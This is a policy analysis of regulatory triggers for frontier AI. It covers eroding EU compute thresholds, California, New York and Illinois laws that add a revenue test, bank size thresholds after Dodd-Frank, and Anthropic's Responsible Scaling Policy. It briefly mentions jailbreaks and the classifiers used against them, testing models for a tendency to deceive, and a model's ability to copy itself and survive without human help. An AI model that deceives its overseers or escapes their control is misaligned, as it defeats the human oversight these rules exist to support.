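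Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 and 80 in its slower and faster scenarios. Both forecasts assume that the largest training runs keep growing, but leading developers don't always use more compute for each new model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

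The two errors don't cancel out. By 2028 the Commission could be supervising 165 models, and the best models below the threshold could still be more capable than any it supervised in 2025.

### Leaders first, others later

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains also help the firms with the most compute. As reaching a given level of capability takes less compute, more developers can do it (the access effect). Each developer also gets more out of the compute it already has (the performance effect). The firms with the most compute apply the same improvements to much larger compute budgets, so they tend to reach new capabilities first.

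If so, a threshold can be useful even though it erodes. It covers the company that first develops a dangerous capability, and regulators can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. The formula gives a rough estimate of that time. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the EU threshold. A model below the threshold could match it after 3.5 years at g = 3, 20 months at g = 10, and about 11 months at g = 60.

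Gundlach and colleagues' results support the idea that leaders benefit most. If the most important improvements work better at large scale, a developer with a small budget gains less from them. The leaders also spend much more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

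But the resulting capability lead is short. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. *Are open models catching up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out how it did so, and finds that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation.

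The four-month lead limits how long defenders have before people outside the leading companies can use and modify a comparable model. The safeguard in the invented timeline took five months to build, so four months would not be enough. The lead doesn't measure how fast capabilities become achievable below the threshold, because some open-weight models are above it.

### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

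A developer can also improve a model after training by using more inference compute. "Reasoning" models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates in its review that the benefit of early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency. Tools and memory can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

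Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and needed about 3% of the compute. Developers can also build on earlier models, and the EU's compute count includes only part of that reuse.

Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows several of these effects together. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 40-fold per year. But the newer model, though smaller, costs more to run because it writes far more text before it answers, and this offsets part of the saving in training.

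Sources disagree on whether that cost protects anyone. Scher argues that running a model is usually cheap compared with the budgets of people who might misuse it, so misuse depends on whether the model can do a task at all. A commenter on the article replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks today's models can do. *The Closing Window* adds that if dangerous results require very large amounts of inference compute, they may be possible only in large data centres, which governments could monitor. A threshold on training compute would not detect such heavy use of inference.

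### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Heim and Koessler answer it directly, disagreeing with her about how well compute predicts capability, how fast a threshold goes out of date, and what a threshold is for.

*Beyond Training* summarises Hooker as arguing that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk. Heim and Koessler point to scaling laws, which show that a model's errors fall predictably as compute grows, but they concede that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. Capability rises quite regularly with compute within a Llama family, which supports Heim and Koessler. The link is much weaker between developers or across years, as Grok-3 and Claude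 3.7 Sonnet show. Hooker's argument therefore seems stronger here, because regulators have to compare models from different developers and years.

Hooker expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, and they want regulators to update the threshold as it does. Even if the shift is gradual, this works only if regulators keep pace with it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre began its work on classifying models in September 2024, and the threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026. Over those 23 months, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen about 8-fold at g = 3 and about 80-fold at g = 10.

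Hooker also objects that a training compute threshold doesn't account for what happens when people use a model. Heim and Koessler barely dispute this and propose adding other measures, such as the number of users.

Heim and Koessler's strongest reply is that compute should be used only to decide which developers have to run tests. They give it this role because developers can estimate compute before training. Many of Hooker's objections would be decisive against a law that used compute alone to settle which safeguards a model needs, but they matter less against this limited use.

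That defence works only if dangerous models are mostly above the threshold. DeepSeek's models are a good test of that condition.

### Testing the remedies on DeepSeek

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and none of them comes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3, the earlier example of a model that rivalled GPT-4o from below the threshold, came out in December 2024 and used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold. It scored 65.9 on the index that Scher uses, whereas Grok-3 had scored between 45 and 50 seven months earlier with about 120 times as much compute.

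The comparison with Grok-3 favors V3.2-Exp, since many people regard Grok-3 as unusually inefficient and the index gives extra weight to skills that developers had only recently begun to train for. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models. None of this makes V3.2-Exp less capable, though, and it would not trigger the EU's automatic test.

The table applies several alternative rules to both models. The falling thresholds start at 10^25 in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run on Epoch AI's list at the time. That run was Gemini Ultra's in 2024 and Grok-3's in 2025.

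| Rule | Threshold in December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Threshold in September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 × 10^25 | Missed | 1.0 × 10^25 | Missed |
| Falls 3-fold a year | 6.4 × 10^24 | Missed | 2.8 × 10^24 | Caught |
| Falls 10-fold a year | 4.0 × 10^24 | Missed | 6.9 × 10^23 | Caught |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5.0 × 10^24 | Missed | 4.6 × 10^25 | Missed |
| Fixed at 10^24, then benchmarks | 1.0 × 10^24 | Tested | 1.0 × 10^24 | Tested |

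#### Falling thresholds

A threshold that falls each year does best among the rules that use compute alone, but its results depend on arbitrary choices, such as when the decline starts. If the threefold annual decline had started with the political agreement in December 2023, the threshold would have been about 3.2 × 10^24 when DeepSeek released V3, and the model would have been about 4% above it. Since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, V3's estimated compute could have been above or below the threshold.

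The number of models covered would also grow quickly. A threshold starting at 10^25 would fall to 10^23 in two years if it dropped tenfold a year, or by late 2028 if it dropped threefold a year. Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025.

A threshold also can't keep falling forever. One NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require only that much in four years if g = 10, and in a little over eight years if g = 3. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

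The same paper considers restricting research that makes training more efficient, so that the threshold erodes more slowly. Forethought's article suggests that this would not work well without also limiting compute, because larger training runs can benefit more from methods developers already have.

#### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan. This makes a relative threshold attractive if the purpose is to supervise the leading developers.

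A threshold tied to the largest training run works badly for DeepSeek's models because it rises as the leading developers use more compute. Grok-3 alone would have raised it from 5.0 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would have needed supervision in January and been exempt in March, despite having the same abilities. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have compute estimates, only six reach 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the threshold to about a thirtieth of the largest run would have covered V3 in 2024 but still excluded V3.2-Exp in 2025.

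Raising the EU threshold has a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26, with periodic reviews. The threshold would then be 26 times V3.2-Exp's training compute, up from less than three times.

#### Compute combined with benchmarks

The remaining option is to keep Heim and Koessler's sequence, compute first and tests second, but lower the compute threshold. With a first threshold of 10^24, DeepSeek would have had to test both of its models. If the standard had been to match GPT-4o, V3 would probably have met it. The lower threshold would also require more developers to run tests. Kumar and Manning count 19 notable models above 10^24 by the end of 2023, compared with four above 10^25.

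This threshold would need to fall too. In late 2025 Scher predicted that by September 2026 some model would match V3.2-Exp's performance with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic who disputed Scher's methods predicted a similar figure, 3 × 10^23. Both are well below 10^24.

Effective compute merges both steps into a single number by multiplying a model's actual compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better measure of risk than raw compute but much harder to obtain. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain is a factor of 2 to 50, so after one year two reasonable estimates of a model's effective compute could differ by a factor of 25. A legal duty can hardly depend on a number that uncertain, and testing the model directly avoids the need to estimate it.

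However, a general benchmark score may not reflect the ability that matters. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number predicts most benchmark scores well, but Anthropic's models do better than it predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model could therefore be more dangerous in cyberattacks than its general score suggests.

DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a regulator can download a new model and test it without the company's help. But by then other people also have copies, and nobody can recall them. To give regulators any lead time before an open-weight model is released, the rule would have to require the developer to test the model and report the results before publishing the weights.

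## State laws that add company size to compute, and lessons from bank rules

The EU's threshold depends only on the model, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws whose requirements also depend on the developer's size. In all three states, the law covers a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

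California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, used the same compute figure, but its second condition was a training cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers added the cost condition because cheaper compute would otherwise have brought many ordinary models under the bill.

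As chip prices fall, a cost condition stops covering training runs it once covered. Under the European Commission's assumptions about an H100 chip, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is about $112 million, so the two conditions in SB 1047 would have covered nearly the same models at first. If chips deliver 30% more performance per dollar each year, the same training run would cost about $86 million a year later and fall outside the bill. The cost condition would have avoided covering ordinary models unnecessarily, but it would also have exempted models just as dangerous as those covered the year before. A revenue condition doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's cost.

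### Two tiers of developer in California

SB 53 regulates foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Such a model is a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

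Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, sets out the duties in each tier. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, or earlier, with the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services;
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities.

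A large frontier developer must also:

- publish and follow a safety framework, which SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework, covering subjects such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with the reasons for it;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
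- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Commentators disagree about which developers must summarise catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports. Gluck's comparison and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* assign this duty to all frontier developers, while the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assigns it only to large ones. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the summaries concern assessments made under the framework, and only large developers must have a framework.

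The revenue test also affects enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but Gluck lists this penalty only for large frontier developers. For a company just above the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. In the invented timeline used for comparing triggers, that would be month 0, nine months before the incident. But a smaller frontier developer doesn't have to publish anything about the model until the model's release in month 7. A large frontier developer should already have a framework by then, so the public and the state would at least know how it intended to test the model.

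Four invented developers show how the two tests work together.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Start-up funded by investors | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | Frontier developer |
| Technology group with a smaller model | 5 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Not covered |
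| Efficient newcomer | 4 × 10^24 | $50 million | Not covered |

Bommasani and colleagues warned that a threshold based only on company size would cover big firms in other industries that were just trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. It doesn't solve the other problem they raised, that a small firm can build a very capable model. The newcomer in the last row has used about as much compute as DeepSeek did for V3.2-Exp, and the law wouldn't cover it however capable its model was.

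The start-up in the second row is a harder case because its model could be as dangerous as the established company's, yet it needs no framework and faces no $1 million penalty. Lawmakers can defend this as sparing new firms an expensive process, but revenue is a poor measure of what a firm can afford, because an AI laboratory may raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything.

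The revenue test can also lag behind a fast-growing company. Suppose a frontier developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, spread evenly over the year. Its 2027 revenue passes $500 million in mid-February, but it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The invented timeline, from the start of training to the incident, would fit into that gap.

### How New York and Illinois differ

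The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. It also covered smaller models made by distillation if they cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the March 2026 amendments replaced both the $100 million condition and the coverage of distilled models with California's wording.

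That made the two laws easier to follow together, but New York gave up one of the few provisions aimed at distillation, a known way around compute thresholds. A company that trains a frontier model and then distils it remains a frontier developer, but if the distilled model is below 10^26 FLOP, the company can release it without a transparency report. A separate company that builds a capable model by distillation may have no duties.

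Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definitions and thresholds as close copies of those in the other two states' laws. The main addition is a yearly audit, in which an independent firm checks whether a large frontier developer has followed its own framework.

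| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 | Probably January 2027 |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for "large" developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main addition for large developers | None (the model for the others) | Registration with a state regulator | Yearly independent audit |

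The Illinois date comes from the state's default rule that a law passed by the end of May takes effect on the following 1 January. The act could set different dates for particular duties.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. California's law has neither limit. New York's location limit will rarely matter for a popular chatbot, since people in the state will be using it, but it could matter for a model that a company uses only internally and outside the state.

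The three laws are similar, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be deliberately coordinated. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. The audit requirement was more contentious. New York's legislature had passed a similar one, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

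The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a first step, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A shared definition makes compliance simpler, but any mistake in it affects every state that uses it. For example, a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be outside all three laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models than any current state law, partly because the Commission can designate models below its threshold.

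### Who is covered, and who can tell

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, nearly four weeks after SB 53 took effect, and only OpenAI was a large one. As far as the public could tell, the law's main duties therefore applied only to OpenAI.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimates put only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above the line, which points to a different pair of companies, xAI and Anthropic. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, Anthropic was also a frontier developer, and its 2025 revenue was far above $500 million. Only xAI is on both lists. Whether it meets the revenue test may depend on the social network X, which it bought in March 2025, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

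The disagreement is possible because companies seldom publish their training compute, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. A transparency report must include details such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, but it doesn't have to state how many operations were used to train the model. If a company publishes no report, an outsider can't easily tell whether its model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law.

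Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier example of this problem, a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Researchers found widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and nobody could tell whether they had to. Frontier developers are fewer and more prominent, so a regulator could ask each of them whether it is covered, but it would still have to rely on their answers or investigate.

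Employees are the most likely check for now. California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities, so an engineer who knew that a training run had passed 10^26 FLOP could report a company that had ignored its duties. The Institute for Law & AI notes some weaknesses in that protection. The law doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing, and the state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

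There seems to be no count by company newer than the one from January. In mid-2026 the law firm Akerman still named xAI and OpenAI as developers that the Illinois law would cover, but only as examples. The number of companies is almost certainly higher by now, since two companies are unlikely to account for all of the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expected above the threshold by 2027.

New York may soon make it clearer which companies count as large frontier developers. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must name its significant owners and contact people, renew the filing every two years, and pay a share of the programme's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of the companies that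 have filed, which will probably be the first official list of large frontier developers in the United States. The list will depend on companies reporting themselves, but a prominent company missing from it can expect questions.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which companies the policy should cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

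### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could instead count spending on compute or combine several tests. The rules would then apply to a covered company's activities as a whole.

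Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that outperformed the other leading models. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, and they think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both models without anyone having to count operations.

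Training compute is also becoming harder to count. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, training after the pre-training stage was thought to use about 1% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, observers put that share at 10 to 20%. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. If later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is 8.6 × 10^25 and SB 53 doesn't apply. If it makes up 20%, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and SB 53 does apply. The result may then depend on whether the developer counts synthetic data or a failed section of training that had to be repeated. The European Commission has published guidelines on several such questions. States that use the same threshold could still answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another.

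Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a trigger based directly on dangerous properties, such as a model's tendency to deceive. They worry that it would discourage testing, because a developer could avoid the trigger by not looking for deception. A spending trigger applies regardless of test results, so it doesn't create this incentive.

Some dangers don't come from any single model, and a law that covers the whole company can deal with them more easily than one that examines models one at a time. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, might together do what one large model can. Or a company might have a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot, and these might be dangerous only when someone combines them.

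A law that covers companies rather than models also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so under a model-based law someone has to decide which changes require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and file an extra report before an especially risky decision.

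#### Objections to a spending trigger

One objection is that companies could split their research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one. Evasion should also be easy to notice when only a few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. This reply seems good, since SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue and a spending rule could count their spending in the same way.

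A company could more easily argue about what counts as AI research. The sample definition covers work whose "express or foreseeable aim" includes broad abilities comparable to those of a typical human. A large technology group could say that much of its spending goes to narrower products such as search or advertising. Auditors are used to classifying expenses, so classifying AI research is probably more manageable than measuring compute, but companies could still dispute borderline cases.

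The more serious objection is that a spending trigger would miss capable models from companies with small budgets. The cost of a given capability keeps falling, so a model that requires $1 billion of research today might be affordable for much smaller firms in two or three years. A developer like DeepSeek could probably keep its spending below $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that it would still be needed, because the leading developers will continue to create new kinds of risk. To deal with capabilities that have spread, they suggest preparing society for misuse, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but admit that they have no very good answer. Their proposal is therefore limited to the purpose that Pilz, Heim and Brown saw for compute thresholds, which is watching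 the companies that reach new capabilities first.

A spending trigger should do that job well. It can apply before training begins because it counts planned spending, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their methods. It also covers investor-funded start-ups that SB 53 puts in its lighter tier. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The $100 million threshold is far below $1 billion, so the bill would reach more of the companies that trail the leaders but would also produce more false alarms.

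SB 53 combines model-based and company-based regulation. A model brings the company under the law, but the framework then covers company-wide matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

### What happened with bank thresholds

Company-size thresholds in AI laws are too new for anyone to know how companies respond to them, but banks have faced similar thresholds for much longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and plan how they could be wound down if they failed. Some lighter requirements began at $10 billion.

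Many regional banks argued that the $50 billion threshold was too low because their failure wouldn't threaten the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Bommasani and colleagues cite that figure as an example of a threshold that concentrates scrutiny on a few firms. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if it saw a need.

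#### Staying below the line

Economists look for avoidance of a size threshold by counting the banks of each size. Without a threshold, the counts should change smoothly from one size to the next. If crossing the threshold is expensive, some banks will limit their growth, leaving unusually many banks just below it and unusually few just above it, a pattern called bunching.

In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from the profit banks gave up to stay below the size thresholds. The more profit a bank gives up by staying small, the more it must expect the rules to cost. The study found that banks did bunch below the thresholds, and that the costs were substantial but well below what banks had reported. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, in *Differential Bank Behaviors Around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), also found slower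 asset growth among banks approaching the thresholds.

An AI company has less reason to bunch below $500 million in revenue. Crossing that line mostly brings duties to write, publish and report, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid them. Bunching is more likely below the compute threshold, because a developer can replace some compute with better methods. Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, it could wait about four and a half months and train an equally capable model with just under 10^26. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the wait would be about two months. Either wait is long for a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals, but a company that is already behind might find it worthwhile, especially as it would also spend less on compute.

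#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that a firm can grow faster than its supervision, which is another weakness of size thresholds. The bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and more than $211 billion two years later. It had already passed the original $50 billion threshold when Congress raised it, so without that change it would have faced the stricter rules much earlier. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold.

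The Federal Reserve moved Silicon Valley Bank to its group for large banks in February 2021, after the bank's average assets had passed $100 billion. Supervisors did not issue their first ratings under the large-bank system until 18 months later, in August 2022. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, two years after the move. Its first Federal Reserve stress test, one of the main duties triggered by the threshold, was not due until 2024, about a year too late.

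Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors did not appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and did too little to make it fix the ones they had found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the looser rules after 2018 and a shift toward less assertive supervision had made the problem worse.

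An earlier start might not have saved the bank. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but the Federal Reserve's severe stress scenarios at the time assumed falling rates. According to the review, higher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would have made the bank more resilient.

#### How far the comparison goes

The lesson about delay applies well to AI, where companies can grow even faster than banks. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, much as bank rules used average assets over several quarters. Such rules keep one unusual month from moving a firm in or out of a category, but they are slowest for the companies that are changing most. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by also counting expected revenue, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule counts planned spending, or by setting a short deadline for the first framework or audit after a company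 crosses the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the risks of AI services are more like those of bank products than those of medicines. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank can make a safe product risky through poor management. They reason that attackers keep finding new ways to misuse AI services, so the developer has to keep responding.

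But size means something different in the two industries. A bank's assets roughly indicate how much its failure would harm depositors and other banks. An AI company's revenue gives some idea of how many people depend on its products, but very little idea of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. A company with no customers could still lose control of a dangerous model or have it stolen. The state laws therefore need the compute test, despite its faults, because revenue alone would not work well.

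Regulators also know far more about banks than about AI developers. American banks report their assets every quarter, and examiners can inspect their accounts. Nothing similar exists for training compute. In the bunching studies, researchers could see an unusual gap in the distribution because the United States has thousands of banks with public figures. There are only a few dozen AI developers, and most compute totals are secret, so researchers could not detect the same pattern even if several companies were deliberately stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

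## Anthropic's if-then commitments and their revision

Training compute and revenue are indirect signs that a model may be dangerous. A dangerous ability is a more direct sign, and AI companies have written triggers based on abilities into their voluntary policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

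### The logic of if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, we must have protective measures Y in place". The developer agrees to delay releasing or developing the model if the measures aren't ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

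In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. A developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting that help. It would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

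People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule. Someone who expects it next year will think the rule brings strong safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, will think the rule requires little more than some tests. But before anyone has seen such a model, they have to agree on what counts as having the ability and which safeguards would be enough.

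Deciding whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, then compare how often they and a control group built a weapon, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can instead use a harmless organism that presents similar laboratory problems, though such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices by chat, which shows where advice helps most.

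Most testers use much simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than guiding a weapons project, so a model that does badly is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with the safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire.

### Anthropic's policy of 2023

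Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the baseline, and the move to ASL-3 had four steps:

1. The capability threshold was the ability to substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Anthropic looked at biological weapons first.
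2. Anthropic evaluated its models each time their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and after every three months of improvements made after training.
3. A model that reached the threshold needed stricter safeguards. Non-state attackers had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing its weights, and states had to be unable to do so without significant expense. Anthropic also had to prevent misuse, with a limit on how long it could take to respond to a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to break its own rules.
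4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause deployment and, if necessary, development.

The first version also called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. If Anthropic's compute grew four- to fivefold a year, like that of other leading developers, and efficiency improved threefold, its effective compute would grow at least twelvefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take less than seven months and a sixfold increase less than nine. Testers would therefore have examined a model again before it could cross the buffer, if they had judged the starting point correctly.

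Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise buffer. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, since frequent testing left teams too little time to improve the tests. More importantly, the revision changed the burden of proof. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance. Now it had to make the case that a model was well below each threshold, and apply the stricter safeguards if it could not.

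Some revisions made the policy less demanding. In the 2023 version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help was a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In the 2024 version, Anthropic made this ability only a "checkpoint" that called for further tests, because it had decided that the level of ability it first considered did not require such strong protection. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

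Anthropic had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood more capable models. So the promise to pause was clearer for safeguards Anthropic already had a good idea how to build than for the ones most likely to force a long pause.

### Claude Opus 4 and acting under uncertainty

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. By then the threshold for them was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protection. The 2024 rule required it if the company could not show that the model was safely below the threshold.

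The ASL-2 safeguards consisted mainly of training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic theft. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, which filter both what users type and what the model writes, and added security designed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), work on these measures began before any model needed them. Starting early was probably essential. In the invented timeline used to compare triggers, work on the five-month safeguard would have to start by month 2, three months before the evaluation, to finish by the release.

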